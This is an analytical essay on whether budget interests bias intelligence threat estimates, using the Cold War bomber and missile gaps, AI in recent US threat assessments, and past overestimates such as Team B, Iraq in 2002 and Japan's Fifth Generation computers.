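Government agencies, like contractors, have to persuade someone to renew their funding each year. An air force's intelligence staff supplies some of the reasons for buying aircraft, so it has a motive to overestimate enemy air power. The best evidence on whether that motive changes the estimates comes from the 1950s and early 1960s, when American agencies disagreed in writing about how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would have. Analysts could later count how many it had built.

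### From a theory of budgets to a testable prediction

The economist William Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, proposed that officials who run government bureaus try to get the largest total budget they can. He argued that salary, reputation, power and the ability to make changes all grow with the budget, so these officials needn't be greedy to want a larger one. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), political economists remember Niskanen's 1971 book mainly for this assumption, although the book is much richer.

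In Niskanen's model, a legislature pays a bureau one lump sum for a whole package of work. The bureau can offer the package as all or nothing, so it enlarges the package until the cost equals the most the legislature would pay. The value of each further unit of work is V = a − bQ, where Q is the quantity supplied and a is roughly the value of the first unit. The legislature will therefore pay at most aQ − bQ²/2 for the package, which costs at least cQ + dQ². In Niskanen's numerical example (a = 200, b = 1, c = 75, d = 0.25), a competitive industry would supply 100 units, while the bureau supplies about 167 on a budget of 19,444.

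If alarming news about an enemy raises *a* from 200 to 220, the same equations give a budget 23 per cent larger, at 23,844. A bureau can therefore gain a lot by convincing its sponsor that the work is needed, and Niskanen expected bureaus to promote themselves by citing a military "requirement" to be met regardless of cost.

Niskanen's paper is not about intelligence, so applying its model to threat estimates requires the added assumption that the agency receiving the money also helps to measure the threat. That assumption held in 1950s Washington. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA study of the missile gap, explains that government directives left military intelligence to the armed services. The office that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates had to rely almost entirely on the Air Force for analysis of Soviet bombers and long-range missiles.

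Benjamin Friedman's argument about organisational interests implies that budgets bend estimates. If so, agencies looking at the same evidence should disagree in the direction of their interests. The Air Force, which flew the heavy bombers and was building America's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), should give the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for defence money, should give the lowest. The CIA and the State Department had no bombers or missiles to buy, so they should fall in between. But if the agencies all shared a mistaken picture of the Soviet Union, they should all be wrong by about the same amount.

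The general theory has a mixed record. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), the first direct test of Niskanen's model, compared the model's predictions about public services and public-sector labour with existing research and found support for neither. The narrower prediction about intelligence could still be right, but the general theory gives little reason to believe it.

### The bomber gap

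At Moscow's Aviation Day in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts inferred that about twice as many existed. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past the stand in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, notes that nobody has confirmed this account.

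Forecasts then rose quickly. In 1956 the agencies projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears, a slower turboprop bomber, by mid-1957, and about 800 heavy bombers in total by mid-1960. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) found that Soviet units probably had only 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears by May 1957. It doubted the forecast of 800 but advised against correcting it at once, for ordinary reasons that had little to do with budgets, partly because more evidence was coming and partly because the officials disliked revising one number apart from the rest.

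*Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide, compares the next two estimates. The last column below comes from the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, as published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. All three columns include tankers.

| Year | Forecast in 1957 | Forecast in 1958 | Estimate in August 1960 |
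|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 90–150 | | |
| 1958 | 150–250 | 100–125 | |
| 1959 | 250–450 | 100–150 | |
| 1960 | 400–600 | 100–200 | 135 |
| 1961 | 400–600 | 150–250 | 150 |
| 1962 | 400–600 | 200–300 | 140 |

The services divided over the 1957 forecast much as the budget hypothesis predicts. The Air Force held that the figures covered only bombers and that any tankers would be additional. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures were too high, and the Navy preferred the bottom of the range, 400 aircraft in 1960 to 1962. But even the Navy's number was about three times what the agencies counted in 1960.

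The U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, supplied the first good photographs. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits five flights over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956 with disproving an Air Force claim that almost 100 Bison bombers existed. The flights didn't establish how many bombers Soviet factories would build next, and a year later the agencies still forecast 400 to 600.

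A team of CIA economists under Edward Proctor challenged the forecast using aircraft tail numbers. The Air Force had assumed that the Bison factory in Moscow worked in batches of ten. Photographs showed tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between, which suggested batches of five and about half the output. The Air Force answered that the sample was too small. Army intelligence sided with the CIA. In Kaplan's account, CIA director Allen Dulles hesitated because the economists were new to aircraft and a correction would embarrass the agency, which had endorsed the old estimates.

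The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in the end and kept about 100 Bears in service.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Within weeks the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. Kaplan writes that the Air Force had forecast 500 bombers and essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs". CIA estimators also accepted the figure, so the missile gap began without the split between agencies that the budget hypothesis predicts.

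The split appeared once the agencies had to forecast launchers year by year. The table draws on CIA histories in Bird and Bird, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the estimates themselves. The estimates include the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) and the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961).

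| Date of forecast | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Mid-1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Main text | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 | |
| | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 | |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | | 400 | |
| | Air Force | 200 | | 700 | |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | | 200 | |
| June 1961 | Main text | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 200–400 |
| | State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 | |
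| | Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 | 850 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | Main text | 10–25 (current) | | 75–125 | |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 | |
| Later count | | 4 | 38 | 91 | 205–235 |

The 1964 figure is an October 1963 forecast, published by the Office of the Historian, that includes 20 to 25 launchers at the test range.

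The further ahead the forecast, the more the Air Force's estimate exceeded those of the other agencies. In February 1960, its figure for 1961 was within the main range, but its figure for 1963 was far above it. There was less evidence to constrain long-range forecasts, and they mattered more for budgets because a missile ordered in 1960 would not be ready for years.

The Army and Navy gave good reasons for their low figures. The first Soviet ICBM was about twice the size of the American Atlas, depended on railways and used fuel that crews could not store in it. The two services argued that American intelligence would have noticed the Soviets building many launch sites for such a missile. A long search had found no site that was even probably operational. In 1960 the Army complained that the other agencies were dismissing this negative evidence as insufficient, and that this led to "unrealistic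 over-estimation".

The Air Force drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence. It argued that Soviet secrecy showed how important the missiles were to Moscow, and that American coverage was too patchy to reveal more than a small part of the programme. It listed about 20 suspect areas in addition to the six for which it thought the evidence was reasonably good. If some of these turned out to be mistakes, it wrote in June 1961, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". On this reasoning, ruling out a suspected site would not lower the total, which is very close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann lists as a sign of threat inflation.

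Outsiders pushed in the same direction. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, brought Thomas Lanphier to see CIA director Allen Dulles. Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, told Dulles that the Soviets had tested many more ICBMs than the six the CIA had detected.

U-2 flights had photographed the Soviet test range in 1957 but missed most of the possible missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960 when a missile brought one down. That August, a Corona satellite returned film with useful coverage of more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The early pictures were coarse, but by the summer of 1961 coverage had improved enough to show that many suspected sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had also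 reported that spring that the large Soviet missile force was a bluff. In a September 1961 memorandum available from the State Department's Office of the Historian, officials conceded that the June figure of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high".

All the main agencies except the Air Force then accepted a range of 10 to 25. Because of the photographs, the Air Force cut its figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50, still twice the top of the other agencies' range. It also cut its forecast for mid-1963 from 550 to about 250.

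### Four missiles, or ten to twenty-five?

People often tell this story with a smaller number. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who wrote in a 2017 memoir that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets "exactly four ICBMs" at a single site, Plesetsk. That figure does not appear in the declassified September text, where the estimate is 10 to 25 launchers.

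The low end of the estimate allowed for a token salvo from a few launchers at the test range and one operational complex, "perhaps Plesetsk". The high end allowed for a few other complexes that nobody had found. CIA analysts settled on the figure of four launchers later, after studying the whole Soviet programme of the 1960s. Ellsberg was close to the truth about Soviet strength but wrong about what the agencies believed at the time.

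In three months, the agencies went from an estimate of 50–100 launchers to a range that allowed for launchers the satellites might have missed, and whose low end was still more than twice the later count of four. If four had been the official estimate, they would have gone from wildly wrong to exactly right. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the later count was 91. On the September figures, Ellsberg's ratio of ten American missiles to every Soviet one would fall to between four to one and less than two to one, which still left no Soviet lead.

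### Was it the budgets or the factories?

A rival explanation is that analysts assumed Soviet factories would run at full capacity. To estimate production of the Bison bomber, the Air Force measured the factory's floor space on captured German photographs, assumed two shifts of workers and a steady rise in efficiency, and added a second factory that it expected the Soviets to build. The low end of the February 1960 missile estimate matched the output of one plant, and the high end matched the output of two. In June 1961 the agencies calculated that one large factory could have produced 200 to 300 ICBMs by then. They knew that capacity was not the same as production, but they had little other evidence.

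The bomber calculation rested on a belief that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy the important targets in the United States. American targeting studies had concluded that this would take about 500 Soviet bombers, so a calculation that produced about 500 looked right. The CIA analysts who had refuted the bomber forecast shared this belief. According to Kaplan, Sputnik ended the argument over bombers because everyone could keep the belief and apply it to missiles.

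The factory explanation accounts for the part of the error that all the agencies shared. In August 1960 the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, forecast 400 launchers for mid-1963, which was 309 too many. The Air Force's forecast was 609 too high. So an agency without the Air Force's budgetary interest still made an error about half as large, and even the Army and Navy forecast more than double the true number.

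It doesn't explain as well why the agencies' estimates fell in the order they did. Estimating missile numbers from production capacity requires assumptions about the number of shifts, the batch size and the number of plants. In February 1960 the Army and Navy chose the assumptions that gave fewer missiles, and the Air Force chose those that gave more. Agency interests could influence such choices without anyone inventing a number or doubting his own honesty. But the State Department, which had no missile budget to protect, also chose the higher figures then, and in June 1961 it again gave a higher figure than the main text. As a matter of caution, its intelligence director argued that policymakers needed to know both the most likely force and the largest the evidence allowed, which he put at 200 launchers.

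The Army and Navy estimates also fit the hypothesis poorly. The Army was seeking money for Nike Zeus, a missile meant to shoot down ICBMs, and the Navy was building Polaris submarines, whose main selling point was that they could survive a surprise Soviet missile attack. A large Soviet missile force would have strengthened the case for both programmes, yet both services estimated low. Perhaps they cared more about denying money to the Air Force, but if analysts can choose the relevant budget after seeing the estimates, the hypothesis will fit almost any result.

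Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, the CIA analysts whose internal account Bird and Bird reprint, observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. John and Joan Bird were also CIA analysts. The CIA won this argument, and winning the disputes about bombers and missiles helped it gain a larger role in military analysis, so its historians had some reason to portray the Air Force as the interested party and the CIA as disinterested. However, the declassified forecasts don't depend on these historians' accounts, and the Air Force's figures are higher than the Army's and Navy's in every forecast that separates the services.

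The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the budget hypothesis. A service's interests predicted fairly well whether its forecast would be above or below the others, mostly where direct evidence was thin, but not how far the whole group was from the truth. The same agencies later underestimated Soviet missile deployments, even though their budgets were still at stake. These cases are also a handful of related disputes among the same few organisations, so they can't show how strongly budgets affect estimates in general.

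### AI in the Annual Threat Assessments

Nobody outside government can repeat this test on AI. The Annual Threat Assessment, a public report from the US Director of National Intelligence, gives only the agencies' collective view, so readers cannot tell whether Air Force analysts wanted stronger language on Chinese AI than State Department analysts did. The Cold War dissents were also secret, and researchers could compare them only after declassification.

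Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the agencies' collective view of AI across three years. In 2024 they described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and focused on what might happen, such as AI helping to develop new chemical weapons. They also expected governments to use generative AI for repression across borders. In 2025 they mentioned Russian deepfakes but paid more attention to Russia's use of AI against drones and China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030. In March 2026 they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", named China as the most capable competitor, and reported that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts.

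On the capability ladder, the military claims moved from describing possible developments to describing actual use. That change would suit an agency hoping for a larger AI budget, but a disinterested agency would have made it too, because AI had become far more capable over those two years and armies were in fact using it. The rising prominence of AI is therefore not evidence either way about whether budgets influenced the estimates.

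One example shows how an interested source can enter official testimony. The director, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate and cited an extortion operation from the previous August in which the attackers had used "an AI tool" against government, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One describes the operation as run from China. The date and the list of victims closely match a case of misuse of its own model that Anthropic published that August, though Anthropic blamed a cybercriminal and did not name China. If it is the same case, the public evidence for it comes from the company that made the tool, and Gabbard's testimony should not count as an independent report.

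### Threat language and the Pentagon's requests

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, the first time it had given them their own budget line. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft.

To justify such spending, officials mostly cited threats other than a rival's AI. When Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, in 2023, she said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified faster drone buying by saying that adversaries produced millions of cheap drones a year. These arguments are easier to check than claims about how capable the software is, because ships and drones can be roughly counted. But a threat estimate alone can't show whether autonomous weapons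 are the best answer to a large navy.

These requests show that the Pentagon had a reason to want the threat assessed as serious, but not that anyone changed the assessment for that reason. A stronger test would compare drafts that separate agencies wrote from the same evidence, and would need a record of which programmes each agency was defending. No such set of documents on AI is public.

### Reasons to play a threat down

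Some critics think the 2026 assessment understates threats. Montgomery and Yang (2026) wrote in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that America's adversaries were counting on the United States to keep underestimating them, and that the assessment did "just that". Writing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington research institute, they criticize its treatment of current cyber operations and of the most likely form of a crisis over Taiwan. They praise its passage on AI, so the article is not evidence that the agencies understated AI.

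Emilio Iasiello, a former government cyber analyst, answered in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* that a public summary is not meant to be as alarming as possible. He argued that cyber threats compete with military and economic ones for attention, and that dramatic wording about any one threat could distort government spending. People who need the names of hacking groups can get them through classified channels. This is a fair defence of leaving out detail, but it is less help to outsiders trying to judge whether a summary is restrained or understates the threat, because the evidence they would need is classified.

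In September 2026 the journalist Ken Klippenstein observed that the intelligence agencies sounded calmer about AI than the industry did. That doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the budget hypothesis, in which agencies with money to gain should sound at least as alarmed as the companies. But the agencies' calmer view wasn't necessarily accurate, and British officials later dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to that same month.

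Budgets can also push estimates down. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to limit deficits, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) recalls the criticism he took for playing down the bomber gap, Sputnik and the missile gap. When his administration lowered its missile forecasts in early 1960, Defence Secretary Thomas Gates explained that analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. He had reason to ask, since the change suited a president who didn't want to spend more. But the new method was better, and even the lowered forecasts were many times too high.

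The 2026 assessment has a gap that may have a similar cause. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI in disinformation or election interference, subjects that several intelligence chiefs had raised at the 2024 hearing. Between the two, the Trump administration had pressed platforms to moderate less and closed a State Department office that worked on foreign disinformation. The agencies may have decided that such operations achieve little, which some evidence supports. They may also have seen no advantage in warning their own government about a problem it had stopped working on. Niskanen's later work allowed for sponsors having their own interests, and an agency that depends on such a sponsor can protect its budget by leaving a threat out.

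## Why have rivals been overestimated where budgets do not explain it?

Budgets explain only part of the missile gap, because even agencies with no missiles to buy forecast far too many Soviet ones. Some other famous overestimates had little to do with budgets: the fear of a German atomic bomb, the Team B report of 1976, the Iraq estimate of 2002, the alarm over Japanese computers in the 1980s, and the expectation that Russia would quickly defeat Ukraine. Each went wrong at a different point between the evidence and the conclusion.

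### The German atomic bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists who had fled the Nazis, among them Leo Szilard, soon feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb before anyone else. Their fear was reasonable because Germany had discovered fission, still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, and had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovakia's mines after occupying the country. Americans came to believe the German project was well ahead of their own, as Houghton recounts in a dissertation on atomic intelligence.

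All this showed that Germany could begin a bomb project, but not that it had built the huge factories a bomb required. Fear led people to assume that it had. *Fears of a German dirty bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a second worry that grew out of the first. The Americans thought Germany probably had nuclear reactors, and if it did, it could use the radioactive spent fuel as a weapon. Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor laboratory in Chicago, wrote a memo about this in the summer of 1942. Nobody had a working reactor until Compton's laboratory started one that December.

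By then the Germans had largely given up on a bomb. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dates the decision to June 1942. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the materials and workers. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, adds that Heisenberg could not rule out a chain reaction igniting the atmosphere. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* puts the German conclusion at the end of 1942. Whichever date is right, research continued on a small scale and never became an industrial programme.

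The Allies settled the question of whether Germany had an atomic bomb by sending the Alsos Mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, to follow the armies into Europe and search captured laboratories. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* credits the finding to this search rather than to earlier scientific intelligence. The method works only in a country that one's own army is occupying.

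### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976 a panel of American experts went further than the wartime scientists by treating a lack of evidence as a possible sign of Soviet success. A board of outside advisers to President Ford believed the intelligence agencies had been underestimating Soviet weapons. It persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let three panels of outsiders review the agencies' secret data. The panel on Soviet aims, which was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and had at most twelve weeks to work, became famous as Team B. Its report, available from the CIA as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers chose people known to take "a more somber view" of the threat.

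Team B's reasoning about submarines shows the problem most clearly. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to destroy, since an attacker had to find them first. The intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had little chance of detecting and tracking them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed to heavy Soviet spending on ways to find submarines without using sound, such as by their magnetism or wakes. Given that effort, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets could already have deployed some of these systems and would deploy more.

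The simpler explanation was that the systems did not work well enough. Team B reasoned much as the Air Force had about missile sites that nobody could find. However, the panel used conditional wording, asked for a full review by neutral scientists, and concluded only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

Nothing published since the Cold War shows that the Soviet navy could find enough American missile submarines to threaten the force. Team B was partly right, because Soviet attack submarines did carry wake sensors, but it leapt from the existence of that equipment to a danger that might overturn the nuclear balance.

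Team B also expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had built fewer than half that many. Diplomacy may explain some of the gap, because the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised in 1979 not to build more than 30 a year.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the panel's outcome. The committee approved of outside reviews in principle and found the other two panels, which dealt with technical questions, more useful. It did not try to judge whose estimates of the Soviet Union were correct.

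Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) credits it with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that foreign leaders think like one's own. That was a fair criticism, and American analysts later made a similar mistake over Iraq. But the institute's excerpts leave out the sentence about how the organisers chose the members, which readers need to judge the rest.

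Team B itself made an argument about budgets, suspecting that the agencies were confident American submarines were safe because they wanted to protect the submarine programme. The agencies may have had that motive, but it was not evidence that the submarines were in danger.

### Iraq in 2002

In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies wrote that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them, and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpile, no mobile weapons laboratories and no substantial chemical stockpile. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, to find out what went wrong. According to its *Case Study*,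 about the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles exceeding the UN's range limit.

Virtually all the information about Iraq's alleged mobile weapons laboratories came from Curveball, a defector who had made it up. German officials had warned about him, but Defense Department officials failed to vet him, and CIA analysts trusted him because his story fitted what they already believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that he was not in Iraq at some of the times he claimed to have done weapons work there.

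The agencies also had no rule for recalling reports from a source who turned out to be lying. Officials already knew another man was a fabricator when his claims entered the estimate. The claims also appeared in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, almost a year after officials had discredited their source. The president's daily brief added to the problem because a run of items on one subject looked like mounting confirmation even when they all came from one source.

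An official review under Lord Butler found similar problems in Britain, criticising "over-reliance" on questionable human sources, the Arms Control Association reported. Postwar checks cast doubt on a high proportion of those sources, according to The Independent. The intelligence service MI6 thought one source credible when he described glass spheres filled with poison gas, but also noted how much they resembled the weapon in the film *The Rock*. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017) takes this detail from a later British inquiry.

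The assumption that Iraq still had banned weapons did more damage than the bad sources it made believable. Given Iraq's record, this was a reasonable starting hypothesis, but the commission found that analysts came to presume it was true and wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. They dismissed Iraq's statement that its aluminium tubes were for rockets as a cover story. The Butler review also found that British analysts had applied a different burden of proof to Iraqi declarations and had leaned towards worst cases.

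Some agencies agreed on the conclusion but not on the evidence for it. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Nobody asked how it thought Iraq could do so without the tubes. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) suspects that the department's analysts were relying on the report that Iraq was seeking African uranium. They had not received the CIA cable discrediting that report because of a technical failure.

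Jervis mainly argues that analysts judged each report by how plausible it seemed, without realising how much they did so. American eavesdroppers had heard Iraqi officers ordering the removal of all traces of forbidden weapons, and Powell played the recording to the UN as evidence of a cover-up. Jervis observes that the same message from Canada would have led to a very different conclusion. According to War on the Rocks, Iraqi records later showed that officials feared inspectors would find residue from a programme that had ended long before.

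Saddam Hussein also had reasons to leave the matter unclear. He had to show that he had disarmed to get UN sanctions lifted, but he wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons. The United States worried him less. Mirror-imaging misled the Americans here, because they expected a ruler under threat of invasion to worry most about the invader. Iraqi scientists also could not account for some missing anthrax, because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him.

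The commission thinks the agencies "could and should" have come much closer to the truth, while Jervis thinks better analysis would have made them less certain without changing their basic conclusion. The prewar evidence about the tubes supports the commission's view on nuclear weapons, but Jervis is more persuasive on chemical and biological weapons.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysis, and the analysts it interviewed all denied it. But few people would admit to bending a judgement under pressure, and the commission did not investigate how politicians used the intelligence. Inspectors found no weapons programmes in the last months before the war, yet neither American nor British intelligence revised its estimates. Jervis conjectures that the American analysts saw war coming whatever they wrote and stopped doing serious work.

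### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The closest precedent in AI is a project that Japan announced in October 1981 and began in 1982. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned a "fifth generation" of computers that would converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason from large stores of knowledge. The designers had ten years to build machines that could draw between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second.

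Western observers took this seriously because Japanese companies had recently captured much of the world market for memory chips, with help from the same ministry. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped found companies that sold AI software, so some of the alarm came from someone with a commercial interest. But the book repeated goals that Japan itself had published.

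Governments and companies responded quickly. American firms formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over a decade on projects such as a driverless vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. Britain's Alvey programme had about £350 million from government and industry. The European Community launched ESPRIT in 1984 amid worries about American as well as Japanese competition.

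Japan's project cost roughly $400 million. It trained many young computer scientists and built working machines that ran logic programs across hundreds of processors, but it did not produce the planned computers that could converse or translate. Ordinary computers improved so fast that few companies wanted the specialised hardware, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Observers of Japan's Fifth Generation project treated its announced goal as a forecast. The planned computer, which would translate and converse, was still on the first step of the capability ladder. Japan's success with memory chips was poor evidence that it would get further, because the chip engineers were improving a product that everyone knew could exist, while nobody knew whether the project's method, based on formal logic, would work. Outsiders could also have followed the project's progress,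 since the researchers published papers and welcomed foreign visitors.

Computers now meet all of the project's goals, mostly by learning from huge amounts of data, an approach the project largely passed over. Its failure is therefore a reason to doubt plans on paper, but a much weaker reason to doubt a rival that already has working models for outsiders to test.

### The Russian army in 2022

Russia's equipment did exist. *Overestimation in Intelligence*, published in Modern Diplomacy, recounts that American defence officials regularly called the country a "near-peer" adversary. In early February 2022 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. The evidence for Russia's strength included thousands of tanks and aircraft, more than a decade of military reform, and successful operations in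 Crimea and Syria.

Five weeks into the invasion, Russian troops were leaving the Kyiv region. They had run short of supplies, failed to win control of the air, and suffered serious morale problems. On March 29 a member of Congress asked General Tod Wolters, who led American forces in Europe, whether an intelligence gap had made the United States overestimate Russia and underestimate Ukraine. He answered, "There could be."

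Satellite images can show how many tanks an army has, but not whether its crews have trained together, its mechanics have looked after the engines, or its officers tell their superiors the truth. Russia's operations in Crimea and Syria also revealed little about these things, because neither required it to supply a large army advancing into a defended country. It took Crimea almost without a fight, and in Syria it mainly bombed opponents who had no air force. Anyone who judges a rival's AI by its stock of chips can make the same mistake.

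Russia's leaders apparently overestimated their forces too, since they sent in their troops as if they expected a quick victory. Jervis had written years earlier that many intelligence failures are "bilateral", meaning that one side is surprised because it doesn't foresee the other side's mistake. American agencies correctly predicted the invasion. They judged Russia's intentions much better than its competence, the reverse of the usual complaint that capabilities are easy to see and intentions are hidden.

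Observers could also overcorrect. Anyone who decided in April 2022 that the Russian army was hollow had trouble explaining how it stopped a major Ukrainian offensive in 2023 with fortifications and minefields.

### What the overestimates cost

The article in Modern Diplomacy claims that overestimating Russia led to no loss of territory or troops. That is hard to know, because a government that expects Kyiv to fall in days has less reason to send weapons that take weeks to learn to use. The article also quotes Irving Heymont, a retired American colonel who argued in 1967 that exaggerating an enemy puts worthwhile goals out of reach and leads to "strategies of desperation".

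The response to Japan's computers cost comparatively little, and some of the money paid for useful research. The Iraq war was by far the most expensive of the later cases, and it killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The intelligence estimate was not the war's only cause. If Jervis is right that analysts expected war regardless of what they wrote, a better estimate might not have stopped it.

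The harm Team B caused is harder to trace. In *Team B*, a 1986 article in the magazine Commentary, Pipes linked the episode to a change in American nuclear strategy. Another article titled *Team B*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examines whether the panel contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. Pipes and his critics both had reason to make the panel look important. The Senate committee found that press reports were wrong to say Team B had turned the 1976 estimate around "180 degrees".

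Belfield and Ruhl make the most serious charge, that mistaken races create the weapons people fear. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, took 0.4 per cent of the country's gross domestic product in 1944. There was no German bomb to deter, but Soviet spies stole secrets from the project that let the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949. Belfield thinks the race may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and argues that belief in a missile gap similarly hastened long-range missiles.

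The decade is a guess. Scientists everywhere had known about fission since 1939, and a British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so other countries would have had reasons to try after the war. Belfield's example of Soviet biological weapons fits the argument better. The United States gave up such weapons in 1969, and most countries agreed to ban them in 1972. Soviet leaders built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because they assumed the Americans would cheat.

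The usual reply is that the scientists were right to start in 1942, and Belfield and Ruhl agree. A commenter on Belfield's essay objected that it relied on hindsight, because a German monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic and nobody could then rule it out. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about a hundredth of what the United States was spending on the war, so it was worth funding as insurance against even a fairly small chance of a German bomb. The scientists were wrong to think that Germany was ahead, but a real possibility that Germany would succeed was enough to justify the decision to build.

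This defence became much weaker once Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter and left the project, the only scientist to resign for that reason. Another commenter pointed out that his colleagues at Los Alamos had access to the same information. The war with Japan gave them a new reason to continue, but many of them had joined for a different reason.

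Belfield's examples cannot show that governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. Belfield conceded this when a reader objected that the essay gave little space to cases of underestimation, and said the essay was meant as a cautionary tale. Official inquiries are selective too. Jervis notes that if Saddam had been hiding active weapons programmes, few people would have cared that the analysts were too certain or had trusted poor sources.

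## When have capabilities been underestimated, and why?

On August 24, 1949, the CIA repeated its estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one five days later. American agencies later underestimated the Soviet missile force of the 1960s, the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. Most people who forecast AI progress in 2024 and 2025 also guessed too low. Some of the causes of these underestimates have also produced overestimates, and at least twice, trying to avoid repeating one error helped cause the opposite error.

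### The first Soviet bomb

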